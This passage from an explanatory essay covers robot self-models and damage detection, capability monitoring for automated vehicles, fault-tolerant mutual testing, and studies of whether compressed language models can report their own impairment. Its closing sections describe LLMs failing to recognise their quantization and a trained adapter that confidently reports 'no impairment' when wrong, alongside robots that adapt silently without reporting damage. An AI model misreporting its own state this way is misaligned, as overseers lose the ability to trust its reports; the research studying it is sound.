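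In one test on the real arm, the team unplugged a motor's data cable, which left that joint stuck at 90 degrees. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The model's prediction error jumped in both tests. The software then searched for the joint angles that would best explain the shape the cameras recorded. With the cable unplugged, the best match always had the same joint at about 90 degrees, whatever the command, so the software classified the fault as a broken motor. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so it classified the fault as a change in the body's shape. Updating the model then took about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training.

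This is the only one of the four Columbia robots whose software classified the fault. Chen and colleagues suggest that the software could automatically produce a message such as "the second joint motor is broken". But it had only two possible answers, and the team left combinations of faults to future work. The message would also have been wrong in their own experiment, because the motor was fine and its cable was loose. A technician who followed it would have gone to the right joint but replaced a working part.

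These arms stood still while outside sensors measured them. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) instead gave a four-legged robot with 12 joints a single onboard camera, pointed at the ground. One network predicts how the robot will move after a given command, and the planner compares 100 possible commands about five times a second. A second network estimates from the images how the robot actually moved. The team then replaced the right hind leg with one whose last segment they had cut in half. The robot veered to the right, and the predicted movements no longer matched those estimated from the images. After half an hour of random movements (7,000 steps), the retrained model predicted well again and the robot walked forward.

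The discrepancy was in the motion of the whole body, so it could reveal a problem without identifying a faulty leg. The check also depends on one camera, so if a knock shifted the camera on a healthy robot, the result might look much like a broken leg.

The most recent of the four needs only ordinary video. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson trained a network on 10,000 small images of a four-jointed arm from one fixed camera. When they replaced a straight link with a bent one, the camera's images stopped matching those the model predicted, and retraining on new images reduced the error. The experiment produced a difference between two images in which a person could see the bend, although a press report carried by Columbia Engineering credits the system with identifying it.

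Those pictures were unusually easy to work with because the team had painted the arms black and blue and placed them against a uniform background, and nothing else in view moved. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tries the same method on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered, noisy scenes, and adds a stage that cleans up the images and separates the robot from its surroundings.

Chen and Tan raise the more basic problem that a model can fit images well without having the right kinematics, the geometry by which the joints move the parts. Hu and Lin's team acknowledge the related limitation that they judged their three-dimensional model by two-dimensional pictures. Chen and Tan's own model stores the position and direction of every joint axis as explicit numbers. In principle, software could compare those numbers before and after an accident to find the joint that had shifted, which would restore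 the readability of the 2006 simulations.

### Are these robots self-aware?

Lipson argues in Quanta Magazine that a system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware. Since these robots simulate themselves, he concludes that they have some degree of self-awareness.

The second premise is true within narrow limits. The networks simulate the shape of a robot's body or how it moves, but not the robot's battery, its planning software or the network that runs the simulation.

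Most of the dispute is over the first premise, and some of it is about what "self-aware" means. An engineer writing on the robotics site Robohub noticed that calling a colleague's homecare robot "self-aware" had little to do with the dictionary meaning, which involves awareness of one's own individuality or a capacity for introspection. Another Robohub contributor writes that philosophers and psychologists use the term for an animal's ability to recognise itself as an individual, separate from others and from its environment. He thinks machines need a new, broader definition, and that nobody has settled on one.

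The Columbia arms do poorly by the psychologists' standard because the researchers separated the robot from the world for them. Chen and colleagues cropped the 2022 arm's camera data to a preset region around the arm before training, although the San Juan Daily Star reported that the arm learned to pick itself out in the world. The 2025 arm was the only moving thing in the picture. Hu and Lin's team compare their method to looking in a mirror, and mention that most primates take their reflection for another animal. Their robot could not make that mistake because its training images contained no other body.

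*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (June 2026) describes a humanoid robot with a harder task. It has to identify its own body, without labels, in a camera view that includes people and other robots. The software compares the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces with the shape of each visible body, selects the body that fits, and trains a self-model on it. This partly answers the psychologists' objection, because the robot does distinguish its own body from others, although it does so by matching shapes.

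Philosophers also distinguish between representing something that happens to be oneself and representing it *as* oneself. The 2025 arm's network takes up 333 kilobytes, and a laptop with a copy of it could predict the arm's shape as well as the arm's own computer can. Nobody would call the laptop self-aware for that. Lipson could correctly reply that the laptop is simulating something other than itself, but both machines run the same simulation. The difference is in how the model connects to a body, and his premise doesn't specify what kind of connection is enough.

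The premise also covers more machines than its supporters may want. Hu, Chen and Lipson remark that almost all robots today use some form of predictive model for control. If simulating oneself is enough for self-awareness, an ordinary factory arm running its manufacturer's model is self-aware too, and more so than the 2019 arm if its model is more accurate. Lipson uses the engineer's hand-coded model as the benchmark for his learned ones. He could accept that factory arms have been slightly self-aware for decades. He could instead require that the robot learn its own model, but that is a different definition, and he would need to explain why a model's origin matters to awareness.

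Objections from the study of consciousness concern feeling. The San Juan Daily Star asks whether consciousness has essential features besides self-awareness, and whether something that doesn't seem conscious to us can count. People constantly predict the results of their own movements, such as when they reach for a cup or climb stairs, usually without being aware of it. If self-simulation can run unconsciously in a person, its presence in a robot is no sign of consciousness. Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015) recounts that after the 2006 experiment, Bongard called it an open question whether humans and animals are conscious "in a similar way". That wording presupposes that the robot was conscious in some way, which the experiment could not show.

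Lipson replies to the critics that self-awareness is a matter of degree. He told Quanta Magazine that it starts with trivial questions, such as where one's hand is going to move, and that the larger questions differ only in that they concern a more distant future. He adds that his definition can be measured, while discussions with philosophers tend to become vague. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he calls self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness and "trivial compared to that of humans".

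This is a good answer to the complaint that the robots have too little self-awareness, but a weaker one to the objection that they have a different ability altogether. Reducing the arm's error from four centimetres to four millimetres would make the model ten times more accurate, but would bring the robot no closer to introspection. Lipson's group has also begun work on robots that model their own thinking, and he expects the two lines of research to meet. He calls the belief that this will lead to human-level cognition "a leap of faith".

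His point about measurement is more convincing. Others can test the claim that an arm has a model of its own body accurate to one percent of its workspace, and the claim is useful to an engineer. Calling the arm "self-aware" adds nothing that the experiments support. Lipson's colleagues have sometimes been more cautious. In a related study of a robot that predicts what another robot can see, the researchers did not claim that their machine was actually self-aware, according to Columbia Magazine.

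The choice of word also matters in practice, because a dispatcher who hears that her robots are self-aware might reasonably expect them to alert her when something breaks.

### Adapting is not reporting

None of the experiments had a robot report its damage to a person. The starfish robot adopted a new gait after losing part of a leg, and the Columbia robots ended up with an updated network. Hu, Chen and Lipson write that the discrepancy in the legged robot's motion can trigger an alarm, and Columbia Engineering's announcement suggests that a factory robot could call for assistance. These are possible uses, and someone would still have to decide how large a discrepancy warrants a message, what the message should contain and who should get it.

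The omission fits the research's purpose of making robots less dependent on people. Hu describes the aim in Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* as a robot that adapts to damage and learns new skills "without constant human programming". A robot that adapts well to damage but doesn't report it is an example of silent compensation.

Some robots adapt to damage without any model of their bodies. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with control adaptation, in which the robot searches directly for behaviour that works. The paper notes that many control-adaptation methods implicitly rely on the damaged robot still moving much like the simulated, undamaged one. These methods also leave the robot with less to report, because it can find a working limp without forming any description of its legs.

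A robot can also receive a description of its damage instead of producing one. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), the software takes a written description of damage to the robot's chassis or drivetrain, the kind a maintenance crew would want from the robot, and uses it to predict how the robot will now move.

Retraining a self-model can remove the evidence of a fault. When a robot's arm is bent, the old model's predictions differ from what the camera records, and that difference could set off an alarm. After retraining, the model describes a bent arm, so the prediction error falls back towards its usual level. The arm may reach less far than it used to, but the new model doesn't mark this as a loss. To report the loss, the software has to keep the old model, compare it with the new one, and send the difference to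 someone who can act on it.

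## Working out what the damaged machine can still do

Comparing an old self-model with a new one produces a statement about a part, such as "the front left leg is shorter" or "the lidar reaches 20 metres", which a mechanic can use. A dispatcher who reads "sensor 3 has failed" would also have to know what sensor 3 measures, whether another sensor covers the same area, and how the driving software combines the two. If the vehicle instead reports "I can no longer stop safely above 39 km/h", she can keep it off fast roads and still use it on slow ones without knowing any of this.

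### From sensing range to safe speed

Suppose a delivery van carries a lidar whose range has dropped from 40 metres to 20. To stop for a pedestrian standing in the road, the van needs room to react and room to brake. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its deceleration and *R* the range of the lidar, the highest safe speed satisfies

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = *R*

and solving for *v* gives

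*v* = −*a* × *t* + √(*a*² × *t*² + 2*a* × *R*).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², this becomes *v* = −2 + √(4 + 8*R*). With a range of 40 metres, the van can travel at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h), covering 8 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking. With a range of 20 metres, it can travel at up to about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h). Halving the range reduces the maximum speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

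The equation also works for combined impairments. If worn brakes can slow the van at only 3 m/s², the van with the weak lidar is limited to 34 km/h. On a wet road that allows 2 m/s², the limit is 29 km/h. The software should round these limits down, since at 39 km/h the van needs 20.1 metres to stop, and leave a margin because a lidar's range has no sharp boundary.

The same fault that lowers the van's speed limit stops a pavement robot from crossing some roads. At 1.2 m/s, the robot can stop for a stationary obstacle in less than a metre, but it needs to detect cars at long range to cross a road. A car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, in which time the robot travels 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. With a range of 20 metres, the robot gets only halfway across the lane before the car arrives.

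### Capability graphs

A vehicle has many capabilities, and each equation covers only one. Engineers at TU Braunschweig in Germany use a graph to trace how a weak part affects the driving manoeuvres that depend on it. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with conventional diagnosis, which checks single points in the system and returns yes or no for each.

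Each node in the graph is a skill, and an arrow means that the first skill depends on the second. *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs* (Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues, 2021) uses lane keeping as an example. To keep its lane, a vehicle has to plan a path, which requires perceiving the course of the lane and estimating its own position and motion. It also has to control its sideways motion, which requires controlling the steering. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom of the graph and the manoeuvre is at the top. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so software can calculate a quality value for each node from the values below it.

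The idea goes back to skill networks in doctoral theses from the 2000s, and the Braunschweig group published its version in 2015. Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, distinguish a skill, which is an activity the vehicle has to carry out, from an ability, which is how well it can carry out that activity at the moment. Designers draw the skill graph before the vehicle exists, and the vehicle fills in the quality values as it drives. Later papers call both "capabilities". (The 2015 paper has the two terms the wrong way round because of a translation error.)

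Nolte and Bagschik's team use a hazard analysis to set the standard for judging the quality values. Their example is an unmanned truck that follows road workers along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h to protect them from traffic. One safety goal is that the truck stays out of the neighbouring lane. From this the team derive a minimum distance of 0.28 metres from the lane marking, which becomes a maximum overshoot of 0.28 metres for the steering controller. While the truck drives, the monitor can compare the actual error with that limit. It also has to track the uncertainty in the truck's estimate of where the marking is, because the truck could steer accurately by a wrong estimate and still cross the marking.

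Combining the values is harder. If steering has a quality of 0.9 and lane detection 0.5, lane keeping could get the lower value (0.5), the average (0.7) or the product (0.45). The lower value makes sense when the vehicle needs both skills, and the higher value when one skill can replace the other, for example when the vehicle can read the lane from a digital map instead of a camera image. An average can hide a useless part, as it did in the robot health score. Nolte and colleagues propose storing a history of how the software calculated each combined value, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice. In 2017 they still considered the choice of measures and rules an open problem.

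The graph can also be wrong. If the designers forget an arrow, a fault in the lower skill will never reduce the graph's quality rating for the upper one, and the vehicle will attempt manoeuvres it can't perform. Jatzkowski and colleagues wrote software that builds the graph from a database of skills and a description of the roads the vehicle will drive on. They compared its graphs with hand-drawn ones and found that the hand-drawn ones lacked some dependencies and, in rare cases, skills. Experts still need to review the automatic graphs because the database may also have gaps.

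### A monitor built on expert judgement

*A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that applies such a graph to data from a real vehicle, an experimental electric one with a motor at each wheel. The prototype covers only speed control, which depends on accelerating, decelerating and estimating the vehicle's motion.

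Each node can be good, probably good, probably bad or bad. The monitor gives each of these four states a probability instead of choosing one. This makes the graph a Bayesian network. Every node has a table that lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of states in the nodes below it. At the bottom of the graph, the monitor uses measurements such as motor voltage, error flags and the uncertainty of the vehicle's position.

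The tables come from if-then rules that experts wrote. For example, if motion estimation is good, deceleration is probably good, and acceleration is bad, then speed control is bad. This takes many rules, since four motors with four states each already have 256 combinations. The software converts the rules into probabilities with fuzzy logic, which lets neighbouring states overlap.

It then reduces each node's four probabilities to one score:

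score = 0.5 + (*p*(good) + *w* × *p*(probably good) − *w* × *p*(probably bad) − *p*(bad)) / 2

The team set *w* to 0.33. A node scores 100 percent when all its probability is on "good", 0 percent when it is all on "bad", and 66.5 percent when it is all on "probably good".

For the test, the team replayed recorded data from the vehicle and added simulated faults. The vehicle was driving at 50 km/h and could either keep its speed or stop. After two seconds, one or two motors failed. At 3.8 seconds, the position estimate became less certain, as it might if buildings blocked the satellite signal.

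| Simulated faults | Lowest score for speed control when keeping speed |
|---|---|
| One motor | 54% |
| One motor and uncertain position | 34% |
| Two motors | under 34% |
| Two motors and uncertain position | 27% |

The scores for stopping remained much higher because the vehicle could still use its hydraulic brakes, which the team assumed to be flawless. Schubert and colleagues suggest excluding any manoeuvre that scores below 50 percent, which would leave stopping as the only option after either kind of fault.

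With one of the four motors gone, the score for acceleration dropped from 90 to 63 percent. This score is based on expert opinion and is not the probability that the vehicle will accelerate as it should. The experts had rated three working motors as "probably good", and the formula turned that rating into a number close to 66.5. If *w* were 0.5, the same rating would give 75 percent. The test also did not involve driving with a dead motor to find out whether the vehicle could keep up with traffic, so it shows that the software applies the experts' rules but not whether those rules are right.

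Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are valid only for this one scenario, and they warn against relying on expert intuition to supervise a vehicle on the market. They want to replace the rules with measured relationships, which the network's structure allows. The safe-speed equation is one such relationship. It would also restore the physical meaning that a label like "probably good" lacks, because a dispatcher can plan a route around a safe speed of 39 km/h.

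### Simulating the task

Another approach skips the ratings of individual skills and simulates the whole task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. It divides a machine's confidence into five factors:

- how well it has understood what the user wants
- how well its model matches the world
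- how good its planning method is for the task
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable
- how similar tasks have gone in the past

The paper gives detailed calculations for the planning method and the outcomes, and discusses the other three more briefly. The outcome calculation, called outcome assessment, comes closest to answering a dispatcher's question.

It starts with a minimum acceptable result, *z*\*, which a person chooses. The software simulates the task many times with its current model, including random events, and records the result *z* of each run, with higher values being better. It then calculates two averages over all the runs. *U* is the average amount by which results exceed *z*\*, counting zero for runs that fall short, and *L* is the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that succeed. In its simplest form, the confidence score is

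*I*ₒ = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*),

which runs from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run exceeds the minimum).

Suppose a robot has 30 minutes to deliver a bag. In 80 percent of the simulated runs it arrives 5 minutes early, and in the rest it arrives 10 minutes late. *U* is 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes, *L* is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, and the score is 2/6, or 0.33. If the customer wants the bag in 27 minutes instead, *U* falls to 1.6, *L* rises to 2.6, and the score drops to −0.24. The robot is the same in both cases, so a confidence score means little to someone who doesn't know what requirement it was calculated for.

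The score depends on how large the gains and losses are as well as how often they occur, so it isn't a probability. In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a machine is equally likely to beat the standard by 25 points or miss it by 5. Its score is 0.67, although it misses the standard half the time. They also point out that a likely small gain with a rare large loss can get the same score as a rare large gain with likely small losses. A variant of the formula uses only how often gains and losses occur. For most dispatchers, the clearest version would be a plain count, such as "I arrived on time in 80 of 100 simulated trips."

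A low score doesn't necessarily mean the machine is impaired. In one simulated problem, a delivery vehicle had to reach its goal before a pursuer caught it. The vehicle followed the best possible plan, but over 10,000 runs the pursuer caught it slightly more often than it got through, so its confidence score was negative. To find out how much of a low score is due to damage, the software could run the simulation twice, once with the model of the healthy machine and once with the model of its current state, and compare the results.

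### Reassessing after a surprise

A forecast made at the depot can be wrong ten minutes later, but constantly repeating the simulation takes a lot of computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose repeating it only when new observations are unlikely under the model. The software can check this by comparing each observation with the simulated runs, which already contain a prediction for every moment of the trip.

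They rate the residual with the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It is close to 1 for an ordinary observation and close to 0 for a very unlikely one. Suppose the robot's simulated positions after 40 seconds follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 50 metres down the road and a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the robot is at 48 metres, the index is 0.32 and nothing happens. If it is at 46 metres, the index is 0.046, which is below their threshold of 0.05, so the software simulates the rest of the trip again from the current position. Even a correct model would produce an index below 0.05 about once in 20 checks, but such a false alarm mostly just uses extra computing time.

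Researchers tested the method in a simulated disaster area, a grid of 50 by 50 squares with three possible delivery points. Craters damaged the robot, and hitting enough of them would end the trip. Dust made its movements less predictable. The robot could see ten squares in each direction. In half of the tests, the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them. In the other half, they moved after ten time steps without notice to the robot. The team compared three ways of choosing a delivery point, with 100 attempts for each in both settings.

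A single forecast at the start and the event-triggered method did equally well when the obstacles stayed in place, and both led to significantly more deliveries than a random choice. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered method led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In a second experiment, the team added and removed obstacles during the trip. The robot's confidence fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier, an improvement that a method that only detected trouble would have missed.

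Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir then tested a real wheeled robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024). They scored how well the model matched reality by taking the lowest surprise index among the robot's position coordinates. Over 20 runs in each condition, the score averaged 0.91 when the model included the sandbags on the robot's path, 0.60 when it didn't, and 0.26 when an unexpected cardboard box blocked the way.

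In ten demonstrations, the robot met a box that it couldn't drive around, and its display changed to "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it past the box by remote control, after which the display showed "very good confidence" and the robot finished the trip by itself. The supervisor was Conlon himself, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not how other operators would use it. (In the team's earlier experiments, forecasts given before a task helped people decide when to rely on a robot.)

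In their simulation experiments, each surprise check took 3 milliseconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. A van driving at 39 km/h would travel about 500 metres in that time, so it first needs to slow down, using a quick calculation such as the safe-speed equation. Each reassessment also used only ten simulated runs, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten about 6 percent of the time.

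### When the forecast model is out of date

A surprise shows that the model is wrong, but simulating the trip again with the same model repeats the error. Suppose a pavement robot has 1,100 seconds to travel its last 1,200 metres. Its model predicts a speed of 1.2 m/s and so a trip of 1,000 seconds, but a dragging brake holds the robot to 1.0 m/s, so it will need 1,200 seconds and arrive late.

| Time since start | Distance covered | Forecast of total time with the old model |
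|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1,000 s |
| 200 s | 200 m | 1,033 s |
| 400 s | 400 m | 1,067 s |
| 600 s | 600 m | 1,100 s |

Each new forecast accounts for the time already lost but assumes that the robot will drive at full speed from then on. The robot repeatedly falls behind its forecasts, yet it predicts a late arrival only after the halfway point. If it replaced the assumed speed of 1.2 with its measured speed the first time it fell behind, it would predict 1,200 seconds straight away.

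After a fault such as a dragging brake, the software would have to find the fault or relearn its self-model before a new forecast was worth much. The experiments by Conlon and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, because the robot could recognise what had changed. In 2023, the forecasting model used the same rules of motion as the simulated world and lacked only the new obstacles, which the robot could see as it approached. In 2024, the real box carried a printed marker that identified it to the robot's camera. One of the simulated obstacles was an area that halved the robot's speed, much as a drive fault might. In the tests of reassessment, the team gave the robot a sensor that recognised this area, so the robot could add the area to its model.

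Until then, the operator's display should show the model's score next to the forecast, as it did in the 2024 demonstrations. The operator has little reason to trust a confident forecast of on-time arrival if the model that produced it has just failed to predict where the robot is.

### A robot that answers questions

An operator may want to ask a machine what it can do instead of watching a score. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its software stores each action as a script that lists the steps, a probability of success, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after the action.

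Before the task, a person asked the robot whether it could dance and how. It listed seven steps, such as raising its arms and looking left, and gave its probability of success as 0.9, a value the team had set in advance. During the dance, the person told it to pause and asked about its progress, and it correctly named the current, previous and next steps. Afterwards, it gave its probability of success as 0.91667. The paper doesn't explain this number, but counting the initial 0.9 as the average of five earlier attempts and adding one success gives the same result.

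If the robot has no success probability for an action, the software multiplies the probabilities of the action's steps, using 0.5 for any basic step the robot has never tried. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, but damage often makes several steps fail together. For example, the dance raises the arms twice. If there is a 50 percent chance that a shoulder motor is broken, multiplying gives a 25 percent chance that both raises succeed. The correct figure is 50 percent, because the same motor either works both times or fails both times.

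Frasca and colleagues list other limitations. The robot's estimated probability of success ignores its surroundings, so an action gets the same estimate in a cluttered room as in an empty one. Halfway through a task, the robot still gives the probability of completing the whole task, not just the remaining steps. They suggest simulating the action in the current setting, which would bring the method closer to outcome assessment.

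A success rate based on past attempts also reacts slowly to damage. Suppose the robot weights every attempt equally and has danced successfully 100 times before its shoulder breaks. After the first failed dance, its estimated chance of success would still be about 99 percent.

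## Whether an impaired system can judge its own impairment

A robot that still calculates a 99 percent chance of dancing after its shoulder breaks is using an outdated record, but the software works as designed. Damage to that software would be a harder problem. Suppose a memory fault in the delivery robot's computer corrupts the program that calculates its stopping distance. The same computer also controls the robot's warnings, so the robot may drive too fast while reporting that it is healthy.

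Cases like this lead to a general argument against trusting self-assessment:

1. The system itself produces the report on its condition.
2. Impairment can reach the parts that produce the report.
3. Nothing independent checks the report.

The sceptic concludes that the report is least reliable when people need it most.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. A robot that loses a wheel is badly impaired, but its computer is intact and can report the loss accurately, while a robot with a small fault in its reporting software may drive perfectly and report nonsense. The premises do support the claim that a robot's report that it is healthy is weak evidence. If a fault makes a robot dangerous and also makes it report that it is healthy, a dispatcher who reads "healthy" learns nothing about whether the robot has that fault. She learns more from an alarm, because either the robot has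 the fault named in the alarm or something is wrong with the part that raised it, and she would want to look into both.

People can also be unable to recognise their own impairment. Some patients with a paralysed arm after a stroke insist that they can move it. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914. It affects the patients' ability to recognise the deficit, so they are not lying. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) cites clinical research showing that the unawareness can be specific, so that one patient recognises a loss of vision but not a paralysis, and another the reverse. It also cites studies in which patients became more aware of their paralysis after watching videos of themselves. The video is an independent check, as is a doctor who can see that the arm doesn't move.

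### Watchdogs, votes and mutual tests

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the machine is built. An ageing laser diode does not affect the computer that reports it. For other faults, designers can run the monitor on a separate processor with its own clock and power supply, so that a single fault is unlikely to disable both the monitor and the system it checks.

The simplest such monitor is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down to zero unless the main software keeps restarting it. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts power to the motors. Suppose the delivery robot's software restarts the counter ten times a second, and the watchdog allows half a second between restarts. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot would travel up to 60 centimetres after its computer froze before the motors lost power. The watchdog needs no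 report from the computer because it responds to a missing signal, as the robot skin's network does when a sensor's pulses stop.

A watchdog detects a frozen program but not one that produces wrong answers on schedule. Some designs also trip when the program resets the timer too early, which catches a program stuck in a fast loop. Others give the computer a small calculation and check the result. The robot with the corrupted stopping distance could pass all of these checks.

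Voting can catch wrong answers. Three computers each calculate the stopping distance, and a voter outputs the value that at least two of them agree on. If each computer is wrong one time in 100, independently of the others, two or more are wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent. If one error in ten comes from a software bug that all three share, all three give the same wrong answer once in 1,000 calculations, and the voter finds no disagreement. The voter can also break, so designers keep it simple or use three voters.

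In 1967, Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien studied a more general problem, in which several units test one another and an engineer sees only the verdicts. They assumed that a healthy unit always judges correctly, while a faulty unit's verdict may be right or wrong. They proved that the engineer needs at least 2*t* + 1 units in total to be sure of identifying up to *t* faulty ones.

Two computers, A and B, are not enough even for one fault. Suppose each finds the other faulty. If A is the faulty one, B's verdict is correct and A's is worthless, and if B is the faulty one, it is the other way round. The verdicts are the same in both cases. (If A passed B while B failed A, the fault would have to be in A, since a healthy A would have failed a faulty B. But the engineer can't count on a faulty computer to give that answer.)

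A third computer settles it, provided that at most one of the three is faulty. Suppose C is the faulty one.

| Tester | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | healthy | faulty |
| B | healthy | – | faulty |
| C | either | either | – |

If A were faulty, B would be healthy and would have reported the fault, but B passed A. The same reasoning shows that B is healthy. Only a fault in C is consistent with the test results, whatever C reports.

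The argument also applies to larger groups. If up to *t* units can be faulty, 2*t* units are too few, because each half could pass its own members and fail the other half, and the verdicts would look the same whichever half was faulty. One more unit is enough if every unit tests every other. Any two possible sets of faulty units then contain at most 2*t* units between them, so at least one unit is outside both sets. That unit is healthy in either case, and its verdicts rule out one of the sets. Two faults therefore require five units, and three require seven.

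A machine that tests only itself is a group of one, for which the formula guarantees a correct diagnosis only if *t* is zero, meaning the machine has no fault.

The third premise is therefore false for any machine with a suitable outside check, but these checks work only under certain conditions. Mutual testing needs a healthy majority, which a bad software update sent to all three computers would remove. The healthy units must also recognise a faulty one when they test it, which is difficult with language models.

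### Asking compressed models about their compression

Language models fit the second premise better than most robots do. A language model uses the same parameters to solve the user's problem and to produce any statement about its own condition, so damage to those parameters can affect both.

Izawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters at lower precision. They used four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. They compressed the models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and 4 bits, using three methods, GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest. For the two smaller models, they also varied GPTQ's group size, the number of parameters that share one scaling factor.

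Only some of the compressed versions were impaired. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, every 8-bit version scored within half a point of its original except Gemma with AWQ, which lost 18.8 points. Qwen3-32B lost the most, falling from 69.1 to 25.8 percent when rounded to 4 bits. A model that fails to report its 8-bit compression may therefore have had no loss of capability to report.

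The team asked each version whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its parameters were quantized, and how many bits each parameter had (16, 8 or 4). Each of the three questions came in 240 variants that varied the wording and the order of the options. The models had to answer with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

None of the models, including the uncompressed originals, could reliably identify its own state. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, while Llama's and Qwen3-32B's answers hardly changed. Izawa and colleagues think such shifts probably come from degraded performance rather than awareness of it, but the models' benchmark scores don't fit that explanation well. Averaged over the compression methods, Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points at 4 bits, the least of the four models, and Qwen3-32B lost 15.7, the most.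 The models' answers did not correspond to how much capability they had lost.

The team then tried a version of the video treatment, showing each model one of its own answers to a benchmark question before asking about its condition. This brought no consistent improvement.

Either the models contained no trace of the compression, or they contained one and did not use it. To find out which, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Each probe had to identify the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Probes that read the activations at the end of a prompt were almost 100 percent accurate from the first compressed layer onwards, and still above 80 percent in the last third of the network.

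The models' answers contained almost no such trace. When the team fed the answers to the 16-bit original and trained a probe on its activations, the probe's accuracy stayed below 40 percent. Even the 4-bit answers were hard to recognise, with 47.6 percent correct for Gemma.

Despite the high internal accuracy, the models may not have had everything they needed to answer. The probe learned from labelled examples of all three versions, but a compressed model has no uncompressed copy to compare itself with. It therefore lacks a healthy baseline, which the drone researchers' method also needed.

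Training helped somewhat. Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit originals to recognise compression in text. When shown one answer at a time, the trained models were right 35 to 39 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. When they could compare all three versions' answers to the same question, they were right 61 to 63 percent of the time. They identified the 4-bit answer more than 85 percent of the time but kept confusing the other two.

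The assumption about healthy testers fails here because the tester, though uncompressed and specially trained, could not tell from a single answer whether a compressed model had written it. Three language models that judged each other's answers this way would not satisfy the conditions of the 1967 proof, even if two of them were healthy.

The team also trained the models to answer from their internal states. They added the same small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to the 16-bit version and two GPTQ versions, and trained it on identical prompts with the correct bit-width as the answer. Accuracy passed 90 percent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 percent, including on question wordings left out of training. In a control with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which confirms that the adapter used differences inside the models.

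But the skill did not transfer to other compression methods. The adapter trained on GPTQ made 8-bit models compressed with AWQ or round-to-nearest answer "16-bit". Even changing GPTQ's group size sharply reduced accuracy, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not produce a general ability. The trained models also called themselves modified or quantized more often, even when they were neither.

A report like this could be worse for an operator than no report. A maker who tested the adapter only on familiar compression methods would measure perfect accuracy and might reasonably trust it. The adapter would then confidently report no impairment the first time the system was compressed with an unfamiliar method.

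Izawa and colleagues suggest giving the model a stored reference for its uncompressed state and treating any departure from it as an anomaly. The departure would serve as a residual for language models, and this approach might generalise better to unfamiliar methods. They also suggest letting models reason before they answer. They tested neither idea. They also tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current systems.

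### Altering a model's activations

Other researchers leave the parameters alone and alter the activations while the model is running. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector (a list of numbers) that represents dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

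To count as introspective under Lindsey's definition, a report has to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** The report would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model trained to answer "8-bit" whatever its precision is accurate when it has 8 bits, but its answer is not grounded.
- **Internality.** The model did not work out its state by reading text it had already written.
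- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state as a state before describing it. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete the phrase "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered anything.

Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. In the main test, the model must report whether there is an injected thought at all, so a tendency to say "dust" would not by itself produce the right answer.

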